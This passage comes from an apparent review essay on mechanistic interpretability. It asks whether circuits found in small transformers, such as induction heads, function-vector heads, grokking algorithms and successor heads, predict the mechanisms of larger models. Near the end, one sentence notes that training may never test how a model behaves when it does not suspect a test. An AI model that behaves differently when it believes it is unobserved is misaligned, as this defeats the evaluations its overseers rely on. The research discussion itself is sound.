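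"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that, after the abrupt change, the difference in loss between early and late tokens was nearly the same in all the models studied, from those with two layers to the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. This weakens the argument from continuity more than the paper acknowledges, because a measure that is nearly the same for small and large models is unlikely to reveal whether the large ones have acquired a new way to learn from their prompts.

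"The large model has the same mechanism" can mean at least three things here:

- **Existence:** larger models contain induction heads.
- **Operation:** those heads copy in the same way as the heads in small models.
- **Role:** those heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

Each claim could be true even if the ones below it were false. For example, a larger model could contain induction heads that work just as they do in a small model but contribute little to what people want the model to do.

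### Do larger models have induction heads?

Later work supports the claim that induction heads exist in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt examined 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on repeated random tokens and found that induction scores were fairly similar across model sizes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy single tokens in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was Llama 3, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as Pythia. These heads thus persist with much more training as well as greater size.

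Attention scores can overstate how many induction heads a model has, because a head can attend to the right token and then lower its probability. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads like this in models with more than 16 layers. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained a billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and found that two of the ten heads with the highest attention scores suppressed the token they should have copied.

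A theory of why induction heads form would give a better reason to expect them in the next model than a list of models that have them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, developed such a theory for a two-layer transformer on a simple task. The model reads a list of items, each followed by its label, then sees one item again and must give its label.

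Their model has 28D² parameters, where D is the length of the list of numbers that represents an item. If D is 64, that is 114,688 parameters. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. In experiments, only three of these 19 quantities ended up mattering:

1. how strongly each label attends to the item before it;
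2. how strongly the repeated item attends to the label that has a matching record;
3. how strongly the model outputs the label it has found.

Together these make an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues let the model learn only these three quantities, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They also proved that the time it takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so when a long context is doubled, the head takes about four times as long to form.

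The proof requires every parameter to start at zero and the data to have no preferred direction, and the model has only attention layers and a final output layer. The task consists only of looking up a label, so it's unsurprising that the model learns to do this. The theory helps explain why training produces induction heads when copying is useful, but it doesn't predict how much a large model will rely on them when it has other tasks to learn.

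Copying does help predict ordinary text. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7 percent of tokens in their training data completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the same stretch of text, so a model could predict them by induction. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which George Wang and Daniel Murfet gave different tokens more or less weight while training a model with 3 million parameters. This could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

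Given these results, a larger transformer trained on text that repeats itself this often will probably have induction heads. The forecast would be less secure if developers changed the training data or the objective so that copying no longer lowered the training loss.

### Do they copy in the same way?

The evidence for the operation claim is more mixed. GPT-2 seems to have a different version of the circuit, although it is a fairly small model. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the heads in their large models, so they defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. This definition leaves open how each head works.

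Feucht and colleagues found that models also have "concept induction heads", which copy whole words instead of single tokens. To find them, they used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Their method had four steps:

1. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string again followed only by "w".
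2. They recorded each head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
3. They gave the model a second prompt that ended in the same way but repeated nothing from its first half, and replaced one head's output at the same position with the recorded one.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability that "ax", the second token of the word, would come after the final "w".

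A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" at that position. If a head's output also makes "ax" more likely one token later, the head is probably carrying information about the whole word. Feucht and colleagues found such heads, called concept induction heads, in all four models. They overlapped little with token induction heads, the ones that were best at copying the next random token. Token induction heads attended to the next token, while concept induction heads tended to attend to the end of the next word.

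They then tested what each kind of head does by ablating it and having the models complete a list that matched a given list of ten words. The matching list might contain translations, synonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2, ablating concept induction heads damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense. Ablating token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. Neither ablation did much harm to copying English words, because the model could use either kind of head. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token induction heads were less clear in Pythia.

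When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token induction heads and asked a model to copy a sentence exactly, the model often paraphrased it instead. Llama 3 rewrote a loop in some code as a single line intended to do the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leaves people able to grasp a word's meaning but not its spelling, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

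This limits what a researcher could have predicted from the two-head circuit. They would have correctly predicted that ablating token induction heads stops a larger model from copying nonsense. They would also have predicted that the model could no longer copy "The cat sat on the mat", which may well be wrong, because the same model has a second mechanism that could copy the words by their meaning.

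The results of Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operation claim is true of some heads and some text. It would be wrong to assume that everything a 7-billion-parameter model copies goes through the circuit that researchers found in two-layer models. The study did not compare models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that copying by meaning appears only in larger ones.

### Do they drive in-context learning?

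The claim about the role of induction heads is the one people would most like to extrapolate to larger models, and it has held up worst. The main alternative explanation involves function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", such a head's output would encode something like "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt credit two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, with discovering function vectors independently.

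To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a method from Todd's group. They averaged a head's output over many correct prompts for a task. Next, they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's function-vector score is

probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it.

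If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.20 (invented numbers), the score is 0.15. The head must have supplied some information about the task, because the shuffled examples did not.

Feucht and colleagues used translation prompts to illustrate how function-vector heads differ from concept induction heads. They took the output of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt and put it into a German-to-Russian one. The model then tended to translate the German word into English instead of Russian. Moving the output of concept induction heads between prompts changed which word the model translated, but not the output language.

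Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, the share of new queries a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. They tested 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, and ablated between 1 and 20 percent of each model's heads. When they simply ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. Earlier researchers had found much the same and concluded that induction heads were important for few-shot learning.

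However, these ablations also removed some function-vector heads, which encode the task. Few heads ranked in the top 2 percent on both induction and function-vector scores, and seven of the 12 models had none. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. As researchers remove more heads with high induction scores, they also remove more function-vector heads.

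Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy then fell by about as much as when they removed random heads. Accuracy still fell a lot when they removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. The gap between the two ablations widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

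Other parts of the larger models may have made up for the missing induction heads, and such self-repair makes a small drop in accuracy after ablation hard to interpret. But the same models did not recover when Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads, so they would have to compensate much better for the loss of induction heads than for the loss of function-vector heads. It seems more likely that few-shot accuracy in these models depends mainly on function-vector heads.

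The token-loss difference showed a different pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

Removing induction heads does reduce few-shot accuracy in some other experiments. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova found that removing a small share of the top induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt say that neither this work nor a study of a 66-billion-parameter model by Hritik Bansal and colleagues accounted for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.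 But Yin and Steinhardt tested the effect of that overlap only in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how much of Bansal and colleagues' result the overlap explains.

### Heads that change during training

A model might need induction heads to develop few-shot learning, even if they contribute little to it once training is finished. Yin and Steinhardt looked at seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. They never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

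One of their two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn the simpler mechanism first and replace it when the more complex one proves more useful. This explains the order in which the heads appear, but not why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because the head also performs other functions, even though it still performs induction. If few-shot learning depended on that combination, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them did substantial harm. Yin and Steinhardt therefore favor the first conjecture, though they call it speculation and suggest testing it by suppressing induction heads during training.

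### Training with less copying

Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Yin and Steinhardt proposed. Their training method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever a model could predict a token by finding an earlier copy of the same pair of tokens, they left that token out of the loss but kept it in the input.

They trained a billion-parameter model this way and another the ordinary way, each on 41.7 billion tokens. On repeated random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached attention scores above 80 percent at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. To check that the loss of copying wasn't just a result of training on fewer tokens, they trained another model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After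 5,000 steps, that model copied random tokens 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for ordinary training and 13.3 percent for HAPAX.

Some few-shot tasks are extractive, which means the answer is somewhere in the prompt. Others are abstractive, and the model has to produce an answer that it can't copy. The HAPAX model was worse at most extractive tasks but about as good overall at the 34 abstractive ones, averaging 19.5 percent against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. These are some of the results, as percentages correct:

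| Task | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Turn a singular into a plural | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Judge sentiment, where the right label may appear in the examples | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Judge sentiment, where it never does | 2.7 | 36.8 |

The last two rows need careful interpretation because, as Şahin and colleagues note, a model can succeed at tasks with few possible answers by copying labels from the examples. When they removed the right label from the examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 percent on average and the ordinary model 15.1. But HAPAX also discourages repetition, which should help when the right answer hasn't appeared in the prompt and hurt when it has. Plurals and past tenses are fairer tests, because excluding the answer from the examples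 didn't change the models' scores on them.

This is evidence against the idea that a model must abruptly form many induction heads before it can learn abstract tasks from examples. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for these tasks. But Şahin and colleagues reduced copying without eliminating it, so a few weak induction heads might be enough to serve as a stepping stone. They found similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks, and larger models might depend on induction heads in ways that didn't show up here.

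### Training with more copying

Sabry and Belz did the opposite and added extra copying to the training data. They inserted strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and phased them out during training. They trained models with about 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters this way, and compared them with models trained only on natural text with the same amount of computation.

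At the two smaller sizes, the added strings made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly more widely, but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text did best on a set of tasks from Todd's group. Sabry and Belz conclude that a training method can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it.

That conclusion fits the smaller models better than the largest. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text also had more induction heads, and had them in earlier layers, so its better performance is compatible with the view that induction heads help. The added strings also replaced some natural text, which may itself have hurt performance, since the models trained on them were slightly worse at general prediction.

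Their ablations seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's. In the billion-parameter model trained on natural text, removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer lowered performance by 19.5 percent, while removing random heads lowered it by 4 percent. But they chose the induction heads by induction score, so they may have removed heads that also encode the task. Several of their tasks also required picking a word from a list, where copying should help. Repeating the ablation while sparing function-vector heads, and scoring extractive and abstractive tasks separately, would help settle the disagreement.

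### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues were partly wrong about large models, and Yin and Steinhardt were partly talking about something different.

Olsson and colleagues discussed few-shot learning but explained that they had chosen the token-loss difference because it was more general and didn't depend on a choice of tasks. They also expected the two measures to correlate on average. However, they stated their hypothesis in terms of in-context learning, a phrase many researchers use to mean few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt think the difference in measures explains most of the apparent contradiction.

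Şahin and colleagues found that the token-loss difference can get worse while a model keeps its ability to learn abstract tasks. This happened over the course of HAPAX training, whereas in ordinary training the measure jumped as the model learned to copy. When they recalculated it using only tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying, the sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared. The measure therefore mostly tracks copying, so we should expect induction heads to contribute to it.

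If in-context learning means the token-loss difference, the role claim may still be true of large models. Induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do, at least up to 7 billion parameters. But the gap between their effects narrows as models grow, which is a reason to doubt that induction heads will still have the larger effect in much larger models. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also doesn't establish that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference.

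If in-context learning means few-shot accuracy, the evidence is against the claim about induction heads' role in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. That role changed with model size even when Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure throughout, so the dispute is not only about definitions. A researcher who had studied few-shot accuracy only in the 70-million-parameter model would have overestimated how much induction heads matter in the larger ones.

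Olsson and colleagues nearly anticipated this when they warned that other mechanisms might matter more in larger models. But they expected any such mechanisms to form during the same abrupt change as induction heads. In Pythia, function-vector heads appeared much later, after more than 30 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues also warned that the token-loss difference could stay constant after the abrupt change while the mechanisms behind it changed, which fits the Pythia results better.

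Short training may also explain why their small models showed no sign of this. Olsson and colleagues trained those models on only about 10 billion tokens. If function-vector heads take as long to form in such models as they do in Pythia, training ended before any could appear. The ablations that provided the best causal evidence would then have been run on models that did not yet contain the rival mechanism.

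## Whether capability gains replace mechanisms or extend them

Few-shot learning in the larger Pythia models depended mainly on function-vector heads, although those models still had induction heads. So a mechanism can survive in a more capable model but matter less there. Three other things can happen to it, and researchers need different evidence to recognize each one:

| Outcome | What researchers would find in the more capable model |
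|---|---|
| Replacement | The old mechanism's parts have gone or do another job, and a different mechanism produces the behavior. |
| Extension | The old mechanism still works, and the new ability fails when researchers ablate it. |
| Decline | The old mechanism still works on some inputs, but ablating it harms the behavior less than it does in the weaker model. |
| Coexistence | The old mechanism and a new one both contribute to the behavior, and ablating both does far more harm than ablating either. |

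Extrapolating from mechanisms works best when a capability gain extends the old circuit, because what researchers learned about that circuit is still true and helps explain the new ability. If a new mechanism replaces the circuit, their account is false of the new model. If the old circuit declines or coexists with another mechanism, their account of it may still be accurate, but predictions about the model's behavior can fail because something else now contributes to it.

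Self-repair makes the last two outcomes hard to tell apart, because ablating a circuit may barely reduce performance even if the model normally relies on it.

### How a network stops memorizing

The clearest case of replacement is grokking, Alethea Power and colleagues' name for a network's sudden improvement on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

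Like Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks, the finished network adds angles. It uses five circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. For every possible answer c to the sum a + b, it then computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

on each circle, where w is the angle between a number and the next one up, and adds the results together. The cosine is 1 for the right answer, because the angle is then zero. On one of the circles, an answer that is too high by one scores 0.71, which is quite close to 1. But if all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is off by one scores about −2.

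Once they knew this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it the network already had at earlier points in training. They used two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when they keep only the parts of its output that belong to the five circles. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when they remove those parts. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as it comes to rely on the general algorithm.

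| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of the middle phase, the network was switching from memorized answers to calculated ones, but its loss hardly changed on either the training sums or the new ones. It improved on new sums only later, as it lost its memorized answers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, attribute the delay to noise from the memorized solution interfering with the general one.

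Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a training rule that pulls every parameter toward zero. Weight decay favors the general algorithm because it can give the right answers with smaller parameters than memorization needs. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks didn't grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares a memorizing circuit with a generalizing one in the same task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this theory of competing circuits correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that had learned to generalize goes back to memorizing. This can happen if training continues on too few examples, since a network can memorize a small set with small parameters.

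Someone who examined Nanda and colleagues' network at epoch 1,000 would have found that it had memorized sums, and would have predicted that the network would keep failing on new ones. However well they understood the mechanism, that prediction would have been wrong, because training was about to replace the mechanism. They could have seen the change coming by tracking restricted loss, but they would have needed to know which five circles to look for, which Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network. Even with these measures, Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

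Grokking also depends on a shortage of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training examples, the loss fell at the same time on training sums and new ones. We therefore can't assume that large language models often replace mechanisms this dramatically.

### A strategy that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a case where longer training favored a less general mechanism, the opposite of what grokking might suggest. They showed 12-layer transformers eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one more image to label. The transformers could either find the same character earlier in the prompt and copy its label, or memorize the label that each character always had during training.

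To tell which strategy a network was using, they randomly replaced the labels in the prompt with 0s and 1s, so that memorized labels wouldn't help. Accuracy on this test rose and then gradually fell, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier researchers had stopped training the same kind of network after 500,000 steps, before its accuracy peaked, so they had no reason to expect a decline. Adding layers didn't prevent the decline. Widening the network made it more gradual, and a penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent it.

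Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced this in a two-layer network with only two labeled images in each prompt. They found that a hybrid strategy replaced the copying strategy. The network memorized which label went with which character but gave that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

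Swapping labels distinguished the two strategies. Suppose character X had label 24 throughout training and character Y had label 25. The prompt now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for the label of X. A network that copies from the prompt answers 25, and one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. Early in training, the network mostly gave the answer copied from the prompt, and by the end it gave only the hybrid strategy's answer. In between, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present.

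The copying strategy used the two-head copying circuit, with induction heads in the second layer. As the network changed strategy, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, all but the very earliest behaved almost as before. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behavior stopped changing.

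So the network replaced its strategy but kept half the circuit. A researcher who found the second-layer heads at the end of training and took them as evidence that the network was learning from its prompt would have been wrong.

The shared half also helped the copying strategy to form. On data that only this strategy could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. The two strategies therefore competed for the first layer and helped each other through the second. Singh and colleagues call this mixture "coopetition".

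Singh and colleagues then wrote a simple mathematical model of two mechanisms that share some parts, in which the faster mechanism persists as long as it does the task as well as the slower one. Copying was the faster strategy, but it was less accurate because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. They therefore predicted that copying would persist if the prompt contained exactly the same drawing, and it did, in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. This is encouraging for projection from mechanisms, since an account developed in a small network held in a larger one. However, the ability fades much more slowly in the larger network, and they stopped training before it had fully disappeared even with the original data.

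Neither paper tested large language models. The 2023 paper suggests that features of ordinary language, such as its many rare words, may delay the loss of in-context learning in these models.

### The same steps with different heads

Extension is easier to find in language models than replacement. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including naming who received the drink, as in Sun and Toneva's experiment, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 percent of the whole model's performance.

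They analyzed the first task in most detail. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the models go through these steps:

1. Induction heads, with help in most models from heads that detect duplicates, provide information about the name that has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from that name.
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. Meanwhile, "copy-suppression" heads lower the probability of John.

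Induction heads, which can copy repeated text, formed after about 2 billion tokens of training, and name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion. The induction heads became part of a later circuit that chooses between names. A researcher who understood induction heads would have understood one part of that circuit but couldn't have deduced the rest from it.

The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started acting as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that role as another head in a later layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

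To check whether the steps themselves had changed, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads thought to carry out each step and measured the effect as a share of the effect of ablating every part that could have contributed to it. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads in the last step. It stayed stable through training and was also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the larger models use the same steps, although with a share of 50 percent, other parts could also contribute substantially.

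The consistency is limited evidence about more capable systems, because all but the smallest model ended up doing about equally well on the four tasks. The larger models had more parameters but weren't more capable in the sense that matters most to forecasters. Tigges and colleagues warn that the pattern could differ on harder tasks, which small models can't do and which may allow a wider range of solutions. They also studied only the Pythia models.

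In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found sequence-continuing heads in a more varied set of models. These heads take an item such as "Monday", "January" or "first" and raise the probability of the next one. They appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers counted a head only if it favored the correct next item for more than half of the words on their lists.

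That test shows what a head can do, but not how much the model relies on it or what else the head does. When they closely examined one successor head in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they found that it also helped to complete acronyms, such as by raising the probability of "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". It is reasonable to expect a successor head in a larger model to continue sequences, but it may do other things too.

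### An ability the smaller model lacked

A better test of the four outcomes would be a task that a large model can do and a smaller one can't. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied such a task in Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that AI Frontiers used as an example of the limits of circuit research. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. They scored three models in two ways, by the letter the model chose and by which answer's text it found most probable:

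| Parameters | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25 percent. The middle model scored slightly above this on the text of the answers, so it contained some of the relevant knowledge, but it couldn't use that knowledge to choose the correct letter. In another test, the task was only to pick the option containing a given token, which required no such knowledge. Again, only the largest model beat guessing.

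Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components near the end of the largest model's circuit, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for most of its performance. Some heads gather information from the text of the correct answer. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its probability.

Like an induction head, the circuit attends to an earlier token and copies it, so it might look like an extension of an old mechanism. But Lieberum and colleagues point out that its heads attend to the letters themselves, whereas a person who knew about induction heads might have expected the model to store each letter's identity alongside the answer's text and look it up there. Knowing how smaller models copy would have helped someone predict the kind of operation, but would have misled them about how the model arranges it.

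To tell whether the circuit in the largest model extends a mechanism that smaller models already have, researchers would also have to look for weaker versions of these heads in the 7-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues traced the circuit only in the largest model. They add that the ability probably depended on scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is especially hard for a network to learn. If so, a smaller model trained on more of these questions might develop the same mechanism.

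### Mechanisms that work side by side

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a language model normally uses many kinds of mechanism in parallel, from memorized passages and crude rules of thumb to compact circuits that capture a general principle. In their view, acquiring the more sophisticated kind doesn't make the others disappear, so they recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task instead of how sophisticated the model is overall.

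When Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, some of its attention heads find the correct letter, while others mostly attend to one particular letter whether or not it is correct. Even the correct-letter heads seem to combine a fairly general feature, such as "second item in a list", with one specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues built a simplified version of these heads from their behavior on ordinary questions, and it worked as well as the original heads on those questions. When they changed the labels to random letters, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads no longer seemed to help.

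Successor heads show something similar in a simple kind of arithmetic, adding one. Gould and colleagues closely examined one head, in which ten features represent the last digit of a number, so that "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a feature. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the model's representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favored "eighth".

For numbers from 20 to 29, such edits worked in 89 percent of cases when the new last digit was higher than the old one, but mostly failed when it was lower. Replacing the 5 in 35 with a 3, for instance, produced a result ten higher than expected. The head is biased toward numbers larger than its input. The last-digit features don't have this bias by themselves, so the head must also use some other information about a number's size.

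Both kinds of information pass through a single head, so this is weaker evidence of coexistence than two separate circuits for addition would be. Still, a forecaster who had found only the last-digit features would have predicted the last digit of the edited result correctly but got the tens wrong.

If a model has two mechanisms for a task, further training or greater size could change how much each contributes without adding or removing either. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, two mechanisms coexisted for a long time before one replaced the other. So if a researcher finds two mechanisms in a current model, either could be the main one in the next model, and predicting which requires knowing what training favors.

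### Is a sudden jump a new mechanism?

When a model suddenly gains an ability, some people infer that it has acquired a new mechanism. Others think that an existing mechanism has gradually become strong enough to affect its test scores. The difference matters for extrapolation because researchers could find and study a weak version of a mechanism in advance, but not one that doesn't exist yet.

The modular-addition network partly supports both readings. It started by memorizing answers and ended training with a completely different algorithm, so it had acquired a new mechanism. But that mechanism had been forming for thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. Suppose (with invented numbers) that leftover memorization gives a wrong answer a score of 5. While the general algorithm raises the right answer's score from 1 to 4, the network still gets the sum wrong. When the score reaches 6, the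 network gets it right, so accuracy on that sum goes from 0 to 100 percent even though the mechanism grew steadily.

For language models, the case for gradual strengthening rests partly on how long components take to develop. Gould and colleagues saw no abrupt change in training when successor heads formed, whereas Olsson and colleagues had reported one for induction heads. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that scoring can make a steady improvement look like a jump. But neither finding rules out a new mechanism, since the improvement could come from the gradual growth of a mechanism that smaller models lack.

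The case for new mechanisms is strongest where a smaller model fails completely, as the 7-billion-parameter model did at choosing letters. Even there, a score no better than guessing doesn't show that the mechanism is absent, since Nanda and colleagues' network also failed on new sums while its general algorithm was forming. Performance on some inverse-scaling tasks recovers in larger models, which also suggests new mechanisms, but researchers observed this recovery only in behavior.

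Comparing the internals of a weaker and a stronger model could settle whether a particular jump in capability came from strengthening an existing mechanism or from a new one. If researchers find that parts of the stronger model's mechanism already do the same job weakly in the weaker model, the jump came from strengthening. If they don't, a new mechanism is more likely, although they may have missed parts that look different in the weaker model. To forecast this before the stronger model exists, they would have to recognize the beginnings of a mechanism that nobody has seen in its finished form.

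### One training run or many models

Much of the evidence about replacement comes from following one network through training. Because each version of the network developed from the previous one, Nanda et al. and Singh et al. could conclude that it had dropped or reused a mechanism. A larger model trained separately may never have had a smaller model's mechanism to replace.

Evidence from single training runs can still be relevant to larger models, even though those models are trained separately. If a large model first learns what a small one learns and then learns more, its early stages may resemble the small model's final state. Tigges and colleagues found some support for this idea in the Pythia models, where models of different sizes acquired their abilities, and the attention heads behind them, after similar amounts of training. A small model that stopped training early might therefore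 have the mechanisms a large model has early in training, but not the ones it ends up with.

Continuing to train a model after pretraining is closer to the single runs. But it is very different from training a small network to add or to label characters, and Tigges and colleagues studied only pretraining.

Most of these circuits also come from models far less capable than the best ones today. Even the more recent comparisons by Feucht and colleagues and by Sun and Toneva used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Chinchilla is larger, but it dates from 2022.

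## Whether harder tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms

Circuits found in weak models would be a better guide to strong models if only a few mechanisms could produce strong models' capabilities. Some researchers think this is the case, because a more capable model has to meet more demands, and each demand rules out the mechanisms that fail to meet it. If they are right, multiple realizability is mostly a feature of easy tasks and should decrease as capability grows.

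Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins use the term "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. For example, many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions, but it could still have many, or a few that differ from one another.

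### Counting the survivors

Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so it could compute 2⁴ = 16 functions. Each task fixes the right answer for one pair, which rules out half of the remaining functions. Suppose also that a small network can compute each function in two ways, like the two formulas for "exclusive or", and a large network can compute each in ten.

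| Pairs the network must get right | Functions left | Mechanisms left, small network | Mechanisms left, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 | 160 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

In both the small and the large network, adding tasks leaves fewer possible mechanisms. But a small network that has to get two pairs right has 8 possible mechanisms, while a large one that has to get all four right has 10. So if developers make a model larger and also give it harder tasks, the number of possible mechanisms can go up or down.

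In the last row, all the surviving mechanisms compute the same function, so no further test of outputs can rule any of them out. Adding tasks also has no effect if they only test pairs that earlier tasks covered. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly argues that networks converge because of the variety and combined coverage of their tasks.

The row with three pairs matters most for AI safety. Two functions remain, and they differ only on the pair that no task tests. Similarly, if training never tests how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test, gains in capability elsewhere may not narrow down the mechanisms behind that behavior.

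### Are strong models becoming more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, such as a photograph. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues take a photograph, find the other photographs that each network places closest to it, and calculate what share of these neighbors the two networks have in common. They average this share over many photographs.

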